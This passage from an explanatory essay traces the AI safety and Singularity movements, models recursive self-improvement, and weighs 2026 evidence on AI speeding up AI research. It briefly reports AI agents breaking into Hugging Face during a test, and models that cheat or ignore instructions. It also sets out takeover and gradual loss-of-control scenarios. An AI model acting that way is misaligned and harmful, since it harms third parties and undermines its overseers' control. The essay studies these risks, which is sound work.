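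The records show that Dario Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, had contact with MIRI, but not that MIRI persuaded him. Open Philanthropy records that Amodei, then one of its scientific advisers, went with Karnofsky to a 2013 meeting about MIRI's strategy. Helping a funder assess MIRI does not necessarily mean that he accepted its ideas, though later writers sometimes infer that his concern about AI came from MIRI. In 2016 he was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which discusses accidents with ordinary machine learning and says there is no need to invoke extreme scenarios. He and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Karnofsky is married to Daniela, Anthropic's president, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that Open Philanthropy largely funded, acknowledged that the marriage gave him a conflict of interest when it introduced an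 interview with him.

### Did the warnings help to start the race?

If Altman is right, people who feared superintelligence helped found the companies that are now racing to build it. There are two other reasons to take the charge seriously. If Open Philanthropy paid its grant in full, it supplied nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million that OpenAI says its non-profit received in donations. Safety research also improved AI products. Ough writes that Christiano and Jan Leike, who had both spent time at FHI, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI used this method to make ChatGPT helpful enough for ordinary people, and ChatGPT set off the race in its present form.

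One reply is that the race would have happened anyway. Geoffrey Hinton and two students showed in 2012 how well large neural networks could recognise images, and Google researchers invented the design behind today's language models in 2017. Neither group needed the Singularity Institute. This argument is strong for AI in general but weaker for the timing, because Google had the technology for a chatbot like ChatGPT and was slow to release one until OpenAI did.

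Open Philanthropy replies that safety researchers have to work inside the leading companies to affect what those companies build. They have certainly done research there that outsiders could not have done. The board seat brought less than Open Philanthropy hoped. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, was among the board members who dismissed Altman in November 2023, but employees and investors supported him and he was back within five days.

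Yudkowsky can reply that he never wanted these companies, and he has called the founding of OpenAI a disaster. But anyone who tells ambitious people that a machine could decide the fate of the world should expect some of them to want to build it first. The early groups probably started the race a few years earlier at most, since cheap computing and better methods would have attracted other companies anyway. Nobody can test that estimate, and a few years could matter a great deal if alignment turns out to need the extra time.

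### The branch that kept the name

Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis promoted a more optimistic version of the idea. In 2008 they founded Singularity University on a NASA campus in Silicon Valley. It was never an accredited university. It taught short courses on fast-moving technologies, mainly to executives and entrepreneurs, and asked students to design projects that could help a billion people within ten years.

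Horvitz and Selman had named Kurzweil's writings as the best example of the utopian view of AI, and Singularity University kept that outlook. After the university took over the Summit and the Singularity Institute changed its name, "Singularity" mostly meant Kurzweil's optimistic version, while people who feared superintelligence spoke of "existential risk", "alignment" and "AI safety". Thiel supported the Singularity Institute in its early years but later stopped and complained that it had become too pessimistic about technology.

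### What researchers find when they study the field

Burden et al. divide the field's history into three periods by reading its main texts. Until about 2000, writers mostly speculated. Writers such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom then used decision theory and probability to describe ideal machines. After 2014, many researchers turned to experiments on real systems. This fits the history of MIRI, which kept to theory for longer than most of the field.

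Sociologists have studied how people in the field decide what to believe. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examine online forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. They conclude that effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and careers), people who study existential risk and AI safety researchers have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. A student might find the subject on a forum, get career advice from people who use that forum, and then do research that some of those same people fund and judge.

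Such a community can easily overestimate how many people have independently reached its conclusions. That is a good reason for caution about a forecast or prize that insiders judge. It doesn't show that the conclusions are wrong, since a group of friends can be right about something others have ignored. The argument also applies less now that governments and companies employ so many of the researchers.

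Standards of evidence differ too. A former assistant director of FHI told Ough that Oxford's philosophers valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by working outside academia, people worried about existential risk avoided its drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Working outside academia was useful when no journal would publish on the subject, but peer review might have caught mistakes that people on the forums missed.

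The field also has few connections with AI ethics, whose researchers mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. Researchers mapped the links in more than 6,000 papers and found that each group works mainly with its own members. The subject itself does not require this split. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers the simple view that any project which aims to reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety, which would include most of AI ethics. But many safety researchers and organisations use the term mainly for catastrophes that future systems might cause, a habit they seem to have inherited from the early groups.

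*A genealogy of AI safety* uses data on grants and publications to show that interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. The ratio is probably this high because AI companies pay for much of that work themselves, which the grant data don't capture. The paper's more important finding is that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023.

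### Governments, and the events of 2026

The early groups reached governments largely through individuals. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, quoted FHI's Toby Ord at the United Nations in 2021. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States made Christiano head of AI safety at its own institute in April 2024. But ChatGPT had given governments a more immediate reason to act by showing voters what AI could do.

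In 2026 the heads of AI companies began to ask for restraint. On 12 September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A letter by employees had a similar title, "Pacing the Frontier".

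Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, the modern term for Good's old concern, was starting to happen across the industry. But the timing owes more to recent events. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. METR grew out of a research centre that Christiano founded. The early groups therefore helped to produce people who could investigate such an incident, and the attack gave companies a reason to give them access.

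The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, owes less to the early groups. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These are ordinary management tools, and the agreement is voluntary. The White House probably took the word "superintelligence", which Bostrom made familiar, from AI companies that had been using it for years. The accord does not include the halt that MIRI wants. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) reports that Trump chose Jay Clayton on 4 October to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

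The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Vinge thought fear could not stop rivals from building dangerous machines. Restraint would require trust, and the channel is a small first step towards it, although it does not let either country inspect the other's computers. The US government calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November.

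## Is an intelligence explosion under way?

Amodei's claim that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry revived a dispute that Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had on *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Both expected machine intelligence to transform the world, but Yudkowsky thought one project would probably pull suddenly ahead of the rest, while Hanson thought many firms would advance together.

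### One project or many

The collected debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky opens with "Fund UberTool?", in which Hanson imagines a start-up that has found a set of tools unusually good at improving each other. The company plans to keep the tools to itself until they are far better than anyone else's, and then to take over one industry after another. Hanson doubts that investors should believe such a plan. His next example is Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s in the hope that better computer tools would help people build even better ones. The tools did help, but the whole computer industry benefited and Engelbart's group stayed small.

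Hanson concluded that a team working alone cannot get far, because each tool depends on thousands of others made elsewhere. He still expected very fast growth. Farming and industry had each made the world economy grow many times faster than before, and he thought machine intelligence might cut the economy's doubling time from about fifteen years to weeks or months. But he expected the growth to be spread across many firms trading with each other.

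Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to redesign itself would be unlike any earlier tool, because each improved version would design the next. A better mouse did not give Engelbart a better brain. He also pointed out that human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzees' and have a similar structure, yet only humans have built cities. If a fairly small change in design can matter that much, a team with a few crucial insights might take its AI from below human level to far above it within weeks or even hours.

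| | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's advantage | Suddenly becomes too large for others to close | Stays fairly small, because ideas leak and firms trade |
| Main source of progress | A few insights into how minds work | Many small improvements and a great deal of accumulated knowledge |
| Who could do it | Possibly one small team | An industry that draws on the whole economy |
| Warning from the economy | Perhaps none | Growth speeds up in many firms at once |

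Hanson's view fits the industry better so far. Several companies have built systems of similar ability within months of each other, at a cost of billions of dollars, and they quickly adopt each other's methods. Yudkowsky was closer to right about where ability would come from. Hanson had defended Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world by hand, but Cyc never produced a generally capable machine. A few fairly simple learning methods, applied to enormous amounts of text, produced systems that can do many things. Neither man's forecast for the later stages has been tested, because people still direct the research.

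They ended the debate without an agreed way to decide who was right. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (MIRI, 2013), Yudkowsky identified the main question as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking a machine gets back when it spends its thinking on improving how it thinks. He considered evidence such as the growth of our ancestors' brains and the improvement of chess programs on faster computers. He asked people on each side to write down the curve of returns they believed in, so that anyone could check which curves history had already ruled out. Economists have begun to do this for AI research.

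### A model of the feedback loop

People who say that an explosion has begun often mean something much weaker than Good did. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that leading developers believed they had reached the Singularity, which it defined as the moment machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. By that definition it has probably happened, since AI systems already help write their successors' software. Two researchers at METR (2026) found that people also use "recursive self-improvement" in different senses, some for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for feedback strong enough to produce fully autonomous or faster than exponential growth.

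In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore ask the more precise question of whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It is a useful test of Good's idea because it separates progress that AI causes from progress that companies buy with more staff and chips.

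A simplified version of their model needs only two quantities. *A* is algorithmic efficiency, so if *A* doubles, developers need half as much computing to train a system of a given ability. *R* is research effort. The model assumes

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β how quickly discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

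g = R^λ / A^β

If research effort stays the same and β is above zero, growth slows as *A* rises. This has usually happened in industries from farming to semiconductors.

Now suppose better algorithms produce better AI researchers. With the number of people and computers fixed, let research effort rise with efficiency, so that R = A^φ. If φ is 0.5, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.5 per cent to research effort. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

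g = A^(λφ − β)

Growth speeds up as *A* rises if the exponent is positive, which means that λφ has to be greater than β. Dividing by β turns this into a single condition:

(λ/β) × φ > 1

The strength of the feedback loop is the product of two factors. The first is the return to research, which is high when effort helps a lot and discoveries get harder only slowly. The second is how much research effort the AI contributes in return. Asking how strong the loop is gives a more exact form of the question that divided Chalmers and Thorstad.

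Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many of them, so φ is 1. Let λ also be 1, and let the first doubling take a year. The loop has a strength of 2 if β is 0.5, and 0.67 if β is 1.5. The table shows how long each doubling takes.

| Strength of the loop | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months |
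| 0.67 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | 48 months |

In the first case, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. In the second, AI does all the research and makes itself 32 times as efficient, yet progress slows throughout, so full automation does not guarantee an explosion.

The infinity in the first case arises because the equation implicitly assumes that every gain in efficiency immediately produces better researchers. In practice, people or AI systems have to train a new model first. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls this delay the generation time and shows that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the delay rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential while remaining finite at every date. For example, if each generation took three months and successive generations multiplied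 efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16, efficiency would rise 1,024-fold in a year.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research from the fairly steady growth of algorithmic efficiency. For that growth to stay steady, research effort must grow just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of discoveries, so the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. They take efficiency and effort to have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1.

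For the other half of the condition they measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI calculates by combining the results of more than fifty benchmarks. Multiplying the computing used in training by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that a similar gain in efficiency does the same. With a return to research of 1, the loop sustains itself if

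(gain in research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1

Each extra point has to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

The gains so far look smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up programming at all. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that its Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point. At 15 per cent per point, the total gain would be more than ninefold.

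Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, as it comes from employees judging their own productivity. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. A METR survey of technical workers in 2026 produced lower estimates, between 1.4 and 2 times. The result also depends on the return to research, for which another study cited below has estimates as high as 1.9:

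| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop if the return is 1 | If the return is 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.07 |

Most of these figures are well below 1, so the conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself is reasonable but uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise the return to research to 2.1 and, with the fourfold productivity gain, the strength of the loop to about 1.2. Other evidence suggests a lower return. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing that went to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is now growing fivefold a year while efficiency still only triples, the return is 0.68. The two METR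 researchers call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the first 12 points made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the last four raised that to four times, each of the last four would have added 28 per cent, far above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising.

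But a loop can pass the threshold and then weaken. Imagine that training a model has two stages, each of which uses 50 units of computing, and that AI makes the second stage a hundred times as efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so the whole process is less than twice as efficient, and further work on the second stage can save at most another 0.5 units. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. Some improvements also have a fixed ceiling. If a program already uses a chip at half its possible speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

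Computing power is another possible bottleneck. Many of the best algorithmic discoveries only help when developers train very large models, so a brilliant AI researcher with no additional chips might soon run out of useful things to discover. But better AI also earns money that companies can spend on chips. This economic loop is slower and is not included in the calibration, but it could keep progress accelerating even if the research loop alone could not.

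Finally, an explosion might occur in only some abilities. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is valid, so AI can practise such tasks repeatedly. It gets much slower and vaguer feedback on whether it has chosen a worthwhile research question or run a company well. AI could therefore become extraordinarily good at improving its own scores while the rest of the economy changed much less.

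### Measuring what AI can do

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of progress. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to an AI system. They fit a curve to the results to find the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. In January 2026 METR put this length at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. It estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

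METR could say only that the horizon of Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and it warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. The horizon is the task length at which a system fails half the time, so estimating it requires plenty of tasks that the system fails. When a system completes nearly all the available tasks, its horizon lies beyond the data, and results on a handful of long tasks can change the estimate greatly. The measure has therefore become least reliable for the most capable systems, which researchers would need to measure to detect an explosion.

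The ECI can still rank the newest systems, and it shows no recent jump. The best score began to rise much faster in 2024 but has risen fairly steadily since. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the average rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

More computing can explain much of that pace. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. At 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase, this adds 9 or 10 points a year, and a tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds another 7. The total of 16 or 17 is close to the observed rise. More than half of the rise may therefore come from added computing, which a self-sustaining acceleration would have to do without.

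Both measures are also limited to models that outsiders can test. If a company used a much better model internally to do its research, an acceleration could begin before it appeared in either measure.

### Measuring AI that does AI research

Another way to judge is to look at how work inside AI companies has changed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff once copied short pieces of code from chatbots into their text editors, and later began using coding agents that write and edit whole files. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see such changes as a step towards fully automated AI research, and others as "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

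Anthropic's own figures, reported in *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), show that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. But the amount of code is a poor measure of research, because an AI can write a lot of code that adds little. To test judgement, Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with its staff's. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025.

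Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover the whole research process. It estimates the share of the work that Claude leads with only high-level human supervision. The estimate rose from about 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a model that overestimates AI's contribution would inflate the result. No outsider has reproduced the result.

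The 26 per cent figure, even if accurate, does not measure how much faster research goes. If that part of the work now took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be higher, because AI also helps people with the work they still lead, or lower, if everybody has to wait for the same experiments. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had doubled the pace of progress.

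OpenAI said on 6 September that it had achieved its goal of an automated research intern. By this it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled person a few days, under human direction. The claim relies on OpenAI's own measurements, and its more detailed figures make the intern sound rather unreliable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed successfully on their own:

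| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large improvements over seven months, but an agent that fails about two-thirds of tasks shorter than a working day still needs a lot of supervision. Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the software that runs finished models.

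Researchers at OpenAI clearly find the agents useful. A chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the typical researcher's daily AI use, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August and $2,400 by October. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the typical answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power. But researchers do not pay for the agents themselves, and heavy use shows only that they expect the agents to help.

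Independent tests of complete research projects are rare. Cunningham and colleagues cite one, Trehan and Chopra's *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), which draws lessons from four attempts to have AI do research on its own. The systems were weak both in "taste", meaning judgement of what is worth trying, and in carrying out the work. Four attempts are too few to give a success rate, and newer models may do better. In the companies' own tests, their models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but fail most complex debugging problems. The weakness in taste fits OpenAI's description of its intern, which carries out well-defined tasks while people decide what is worth doing.

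### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most important evidence comes from a later investigation by METR, which Anthropic invited to check its claim that it had not reached a twofold acceleration. METR's staff spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying the company's internal data and interviewing the people who build its models. 80,000 Hours reports that METR saw test scores for every model Anthropic had built, including three unreleased ones that were better than anything the public could use. The scores began to rise about twice as fast around October 2025.

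METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It ruled out extra computing power as the cause. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI's contribution. If the effects of the different causes add up, Anthropic would have been improving its AI only about 1.2 times as fast as a year earlier without AI's contribution.

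This does not necessarily contradict the steady rise of the ECI, because METR's data also included unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump when Mythos appeared. Anthropic could also have sped up while the industry as a whole did not. METR's estimate does not prove that Anthropic was wrong in August, since it describes the position in October. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought that by October Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

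The report has a serious weakness, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds, in a summary reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation. But outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure, the one that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

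If the acceleration were self-sustaining, the line would keep getting steeper, whereas a line that becomes twice as steep and then stays straight shows faster progress at a new constant rate. The two are hard to tell apart with one year of data, so METR's result shows that AI is probably speeding up AI research a good deal at one company, but not that the process has begun to sustain itself.

### Hinton's warning and Naam's doubts

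On 28 September 2026, before METR had finished, 22 researchers published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which warns that AI could compress years of progress into months or less. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. Another is Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired the sceptical 2009 panel. His participation is a sign of how far opinion has moved among AI researchers.

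The argument depends on being able to copy AI researchers. A leading company employs a few thousand researchers, but once AI matched the best of them, the company's existing computers could run the equivalent of millions. According to Dong Jing's summary for Wallstreetcn, the authors draw on studies of three areas of AI research whose central estimates of the return to research range from about 1.2 to 1.9. In the model above, progress accelerates if the return is greater than 1, AI does all the research, and doubling its efficiency doubles the number of researchers. The authors calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation.

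This forecast makes the large assumption that AI does everything and that past returns continue. Those returns come from a period when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew together. If researchers multiplied a thousandfold while computing power grew much more slowly, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports that the forecasters recognise such limits, including shortages of data and computing power, models that cheat or ignore instructions, and the three months or more that it takes to train a large model. They say the explosion has not begun, but that the newest systems are probably approaching the point where it could.

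The technology writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published the same month. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects progress to be very fast compared with other technologies, but he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If his threshold is the same as the one in the model above, the loop's strength is now between 0.1 and 0.2. The lowest estimate in the table of productivity gains, 0.14, falls in that range, so his view is reasonable if workers' more modest reports are right.

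Some newer evidence counts against Naam. He saw no improvement in OpenAI's results on real research tasks, but the company's later figures show agents doing about twice as well in October as in March. METR's estimate would also be surprising if the loop were as weak as he thinks. He did say that he could be wrong and that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

Naam and Chan and colleagues can both be right about different stages. While people do most of the research, a better model adds only a little to the total effort, so the feedback loop is weak. If AI took over the remaining work, each improvement would add to the whole workforce, and the loop could become several times stronger even if discoveries stayed just as hard to make. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI can take over the last and hardest parts of research, such as choosing good questions, and whether a shortage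 of computing power would then limit progress. Nobody has data on either, because no company has fully automated its research.

### What would confirm or refute it

The clearest confirmation would be progress that kept getting faster while computing power and staff stayed roughly constant. Since companies keep buying more chips, researchers would have to subtract the effect of the added computing power, as METR tried to do at Anthropic. If the pace there doubled again, and then again after a shorter interval, and extra computing power could not account for it, an intelligence explosion would be the best explanation. If progress instead held steady at twice its earlier rate, the acceleration of October 2025 would look like a one-time speedup.

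Companies could measure the loop's strength directly by giving randomly chosen teams a new model while others kept the previous one, holding each team's computing budget fixed, and comparing how much they discovered. Gains of more than 15 per cent per ECI point, repeated over several models, would put the loop above Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. Gains that stayed at a few per cent while the models continued to improve would support Naam's view. Companies would also have to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, which outsiders now mostly have to guess.

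The time between generations is easier to observe. If training and testing a new model still take months in 2028, progress may be very fast, but Ord's result rules out anything like the ever shorter doublings that Yudkowsky described in 1996. If the interval falls to weeks and then days, that limit will be disappearing.

Progress outside programming and mathematics also matters, because an explosion confined to tasks that computers can check would be real but much narrower than the one Good described. In the 2008 dispute, the evidence to watch is the gap between companies. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if the leader's advantage grew with every generation until competitors could no longer copy its methods in time, and Hanson's would if several companies accelerated together.

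The strongest evidence against an explosion would be the automation of AI research without faster progress. Anthropic's index could rise from 26 per cent to nearly 100, and independent judges could accept the agents' research, while new models arrived and improved at about the same rate as before. Good's argument would then have failed under the conditions he thought would make an explosion certain.

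## Do the dangers and benefits these groups foresee depend on a Singularity?

Even without an intelligence explosion, companies might build machines that can do the work of the world's best scientists. Such machines could bring about much of what people fear or hope for from the Singularity, and weaker machines could bring about some of it.

The main authors and organisations expected rather different things. Vinge thought extinction might not be the most frightening possibility. He also imagined minds about as capable as ours that worked as parts of larger machines and were so single-minded that we would think them mad. Kurzweil's hopes went furthest. According to *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), by the religion scholar Robert Geraci, Kurzweil expects people to copy their minds into machines, live forever and even bring back the dead by simulating them.

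| | Feared | Hoped for |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Extinction; human-like minds reduced to components; mass unemployment | People becoming their own successors and living as long as the universe allows |
| Kurzweil | Engineered viruses, self-copying nanotechnology and hostile AI | Merger with machines and an end to ageing and death |
| Chalmers | Extinction; an arms race between warring machines; the power to destroy the planet | Cures for all known diseases, an end to poverty and great scientific advances |
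| Singularity Institute | An AI with the wrong goals that kills everybody | A Friendly AI that prevents other catastrophes |
| Lifeboat Foundation | Malevolent or badly designed AI; robot soldiers; people with no reason to do anything useful | Solutions to disease, hunger and energy shortages |

### Which of them need an intelligence explosion?

*Extinction of the human species* describes three ways AI might lead to a global catastrophe. People might use it to fight more destructive wars. It might advance sciences such as biology faster than governments can regulate them. Or people might lose control of a general AI that plans better than they do. Only the loss of control involves AI above the human level, and even that AI could arrive gradually.

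*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the related argument that existing systems could worsen other existential risks. A flood of convincing false messages during a nuclear crisis would be dangerous even if the program that wrote them were far less capable than a person.

| Danger or benefit | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI arms race | Neither an explosion nor human-level AI | Rivals only have to believe that better AI will give them an advantage |
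| Engineered pandemic | Neither | Specialised AI could help people design a virus |
| Mass unemployment | Roughly human-level AI | Machines would have to do most jobs more cheaply than people |
| Gradual loss of control | Roughly human-level AI | People could come to depend on machines whose work they cannot check |
| Sudden takeover by one AI | Probably an explosion | The AI would have to get far ahead before anyone could respond |
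| Cures for many diseases | Neither | Specialised AI already helps medical researchers |
| Abundance | Human-level AI and good robots | Machines could do most of the work |
| Very long life | Unclear | Nobody knows how hard ageing is to treat |
| Merger with machines by 2045 | Probably an explosion | The necessary links to the brain are far beyond existing technology |

The Singularity Institute's main hope is that well-aligned AI could reduce other existential risks, such as engineered pandemics. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* cites Yudkowsky and Bostrom for this view. Ordinary AI could do some of this, for example by helping to design vaccines. But Yudkowsky originally wanted a machine powerful enough to stop anybody from causing a catastrophe, which would have to be stronger than all its rivals combined.

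### Losing control when progress is slow

Even if AI reached the human level and then improved too slowly for any system to outwit humanity, companies would still hand decisions over to it because it would be cheaper and faster than their staff.

Suppose a bank's AI makes 10,000 loan decisions a day and its employees can check 5,000 of them. If the number of decisions doubles every two years, after ten years the AI makes 320,000 a day and the employees can check only one in 64. The AI may be no more intelligent than before, but hardly anybody at the bank now knows how it treats borrowers. A bank that went back to human decisions would lose customers to its competitors. If armies, power companies and governments came to rely on AI in the same way, people might lose control without any machine seizing it, and be unable to take it back.

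Slow progress gives people more chances to notice such problems and correct them. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a limited loss of control that outsiders could investigate afterwards. But slow progress also exposes people to the danger for longer. If the chance of losing control permanently were 1 per cent a year, it would add up to about 39 per cent over fifty years. If people learned from their mistakes and halved the yearly risk every decade, the total would be about 18 per cent. A sudden intelligence explosion with a single 25 per cent chance of disaster would be less dangerous than slow progress in the first case and more dangerous in the second.

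So the danger remains without an intelligence explosion, but different precautions become useful. Before an explosion, people would need methods that worked the first time, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book. If progress is slow, people can rely more on inspections, tests of each new system, and laws requiring companies to keep enough staff to overrule their machines.

### Faster medical research

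Suppose a new drug takes five years of laboratory work and then seven years of human trials and approval. *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* points out that even a human-level AI could think at digital speed without resting, and could design and carry out its own research. Its owners could also run many copies. If this made the laboratory work ten times as fast, the drug would take seven and a half years instead of 12. A superintelligence that finished the laboratory work in an afternoon would save only another six months.

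Choosing better drug candidates may matter more than speed. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI helped researchers raise the success rate to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many drugs, even if trials were no faster.

An intelligence explosion would matter most if a superintelligence could predict a drug's effects so accurately that doctors no longer needed trials. This may be possible, but the machine would first need measurements of human bodies that take time to collect. Treatments for ageing would be especially slow to test, because the most direct way to show that one adds thirty years to people's lives is to wait and see how long they live.

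Cures for many diseases therefore do not depend on a Singularity, though Chalmers's cure for *all* of them might. This weakens a common reason to hurry towards superintelligence. If less powerful AI can provide most of the medical benefit for the next few decades, people would give up fairly little by stopping there for a while. Waiting would harm patients whose diseases only a superintelligence could cure.

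### Chalmers's advice on shaping the outcome

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers recommended trying to build AI from human minds first, by emulating brains or enhancing them. The resulting systems would probably keep the basic values of the people they came from. Human values are far from perfect, but we understand their faults fairly well. Emulation might also let people keep up with the machines rather than die out, live apart from them or live as their inferiors.

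He thought it quite possible that AI designed from scratch would come first. If it did, he thought its designers should make it value human survival, human well-being and obedience to human commands, along with things such as science, peace and justice. They could make it want our wishes to come true, but it might then change our wishes to make them easier to satisfy. They could instead make it value the same things as we do, such as scientific discovery, but it might then compete with us for them.

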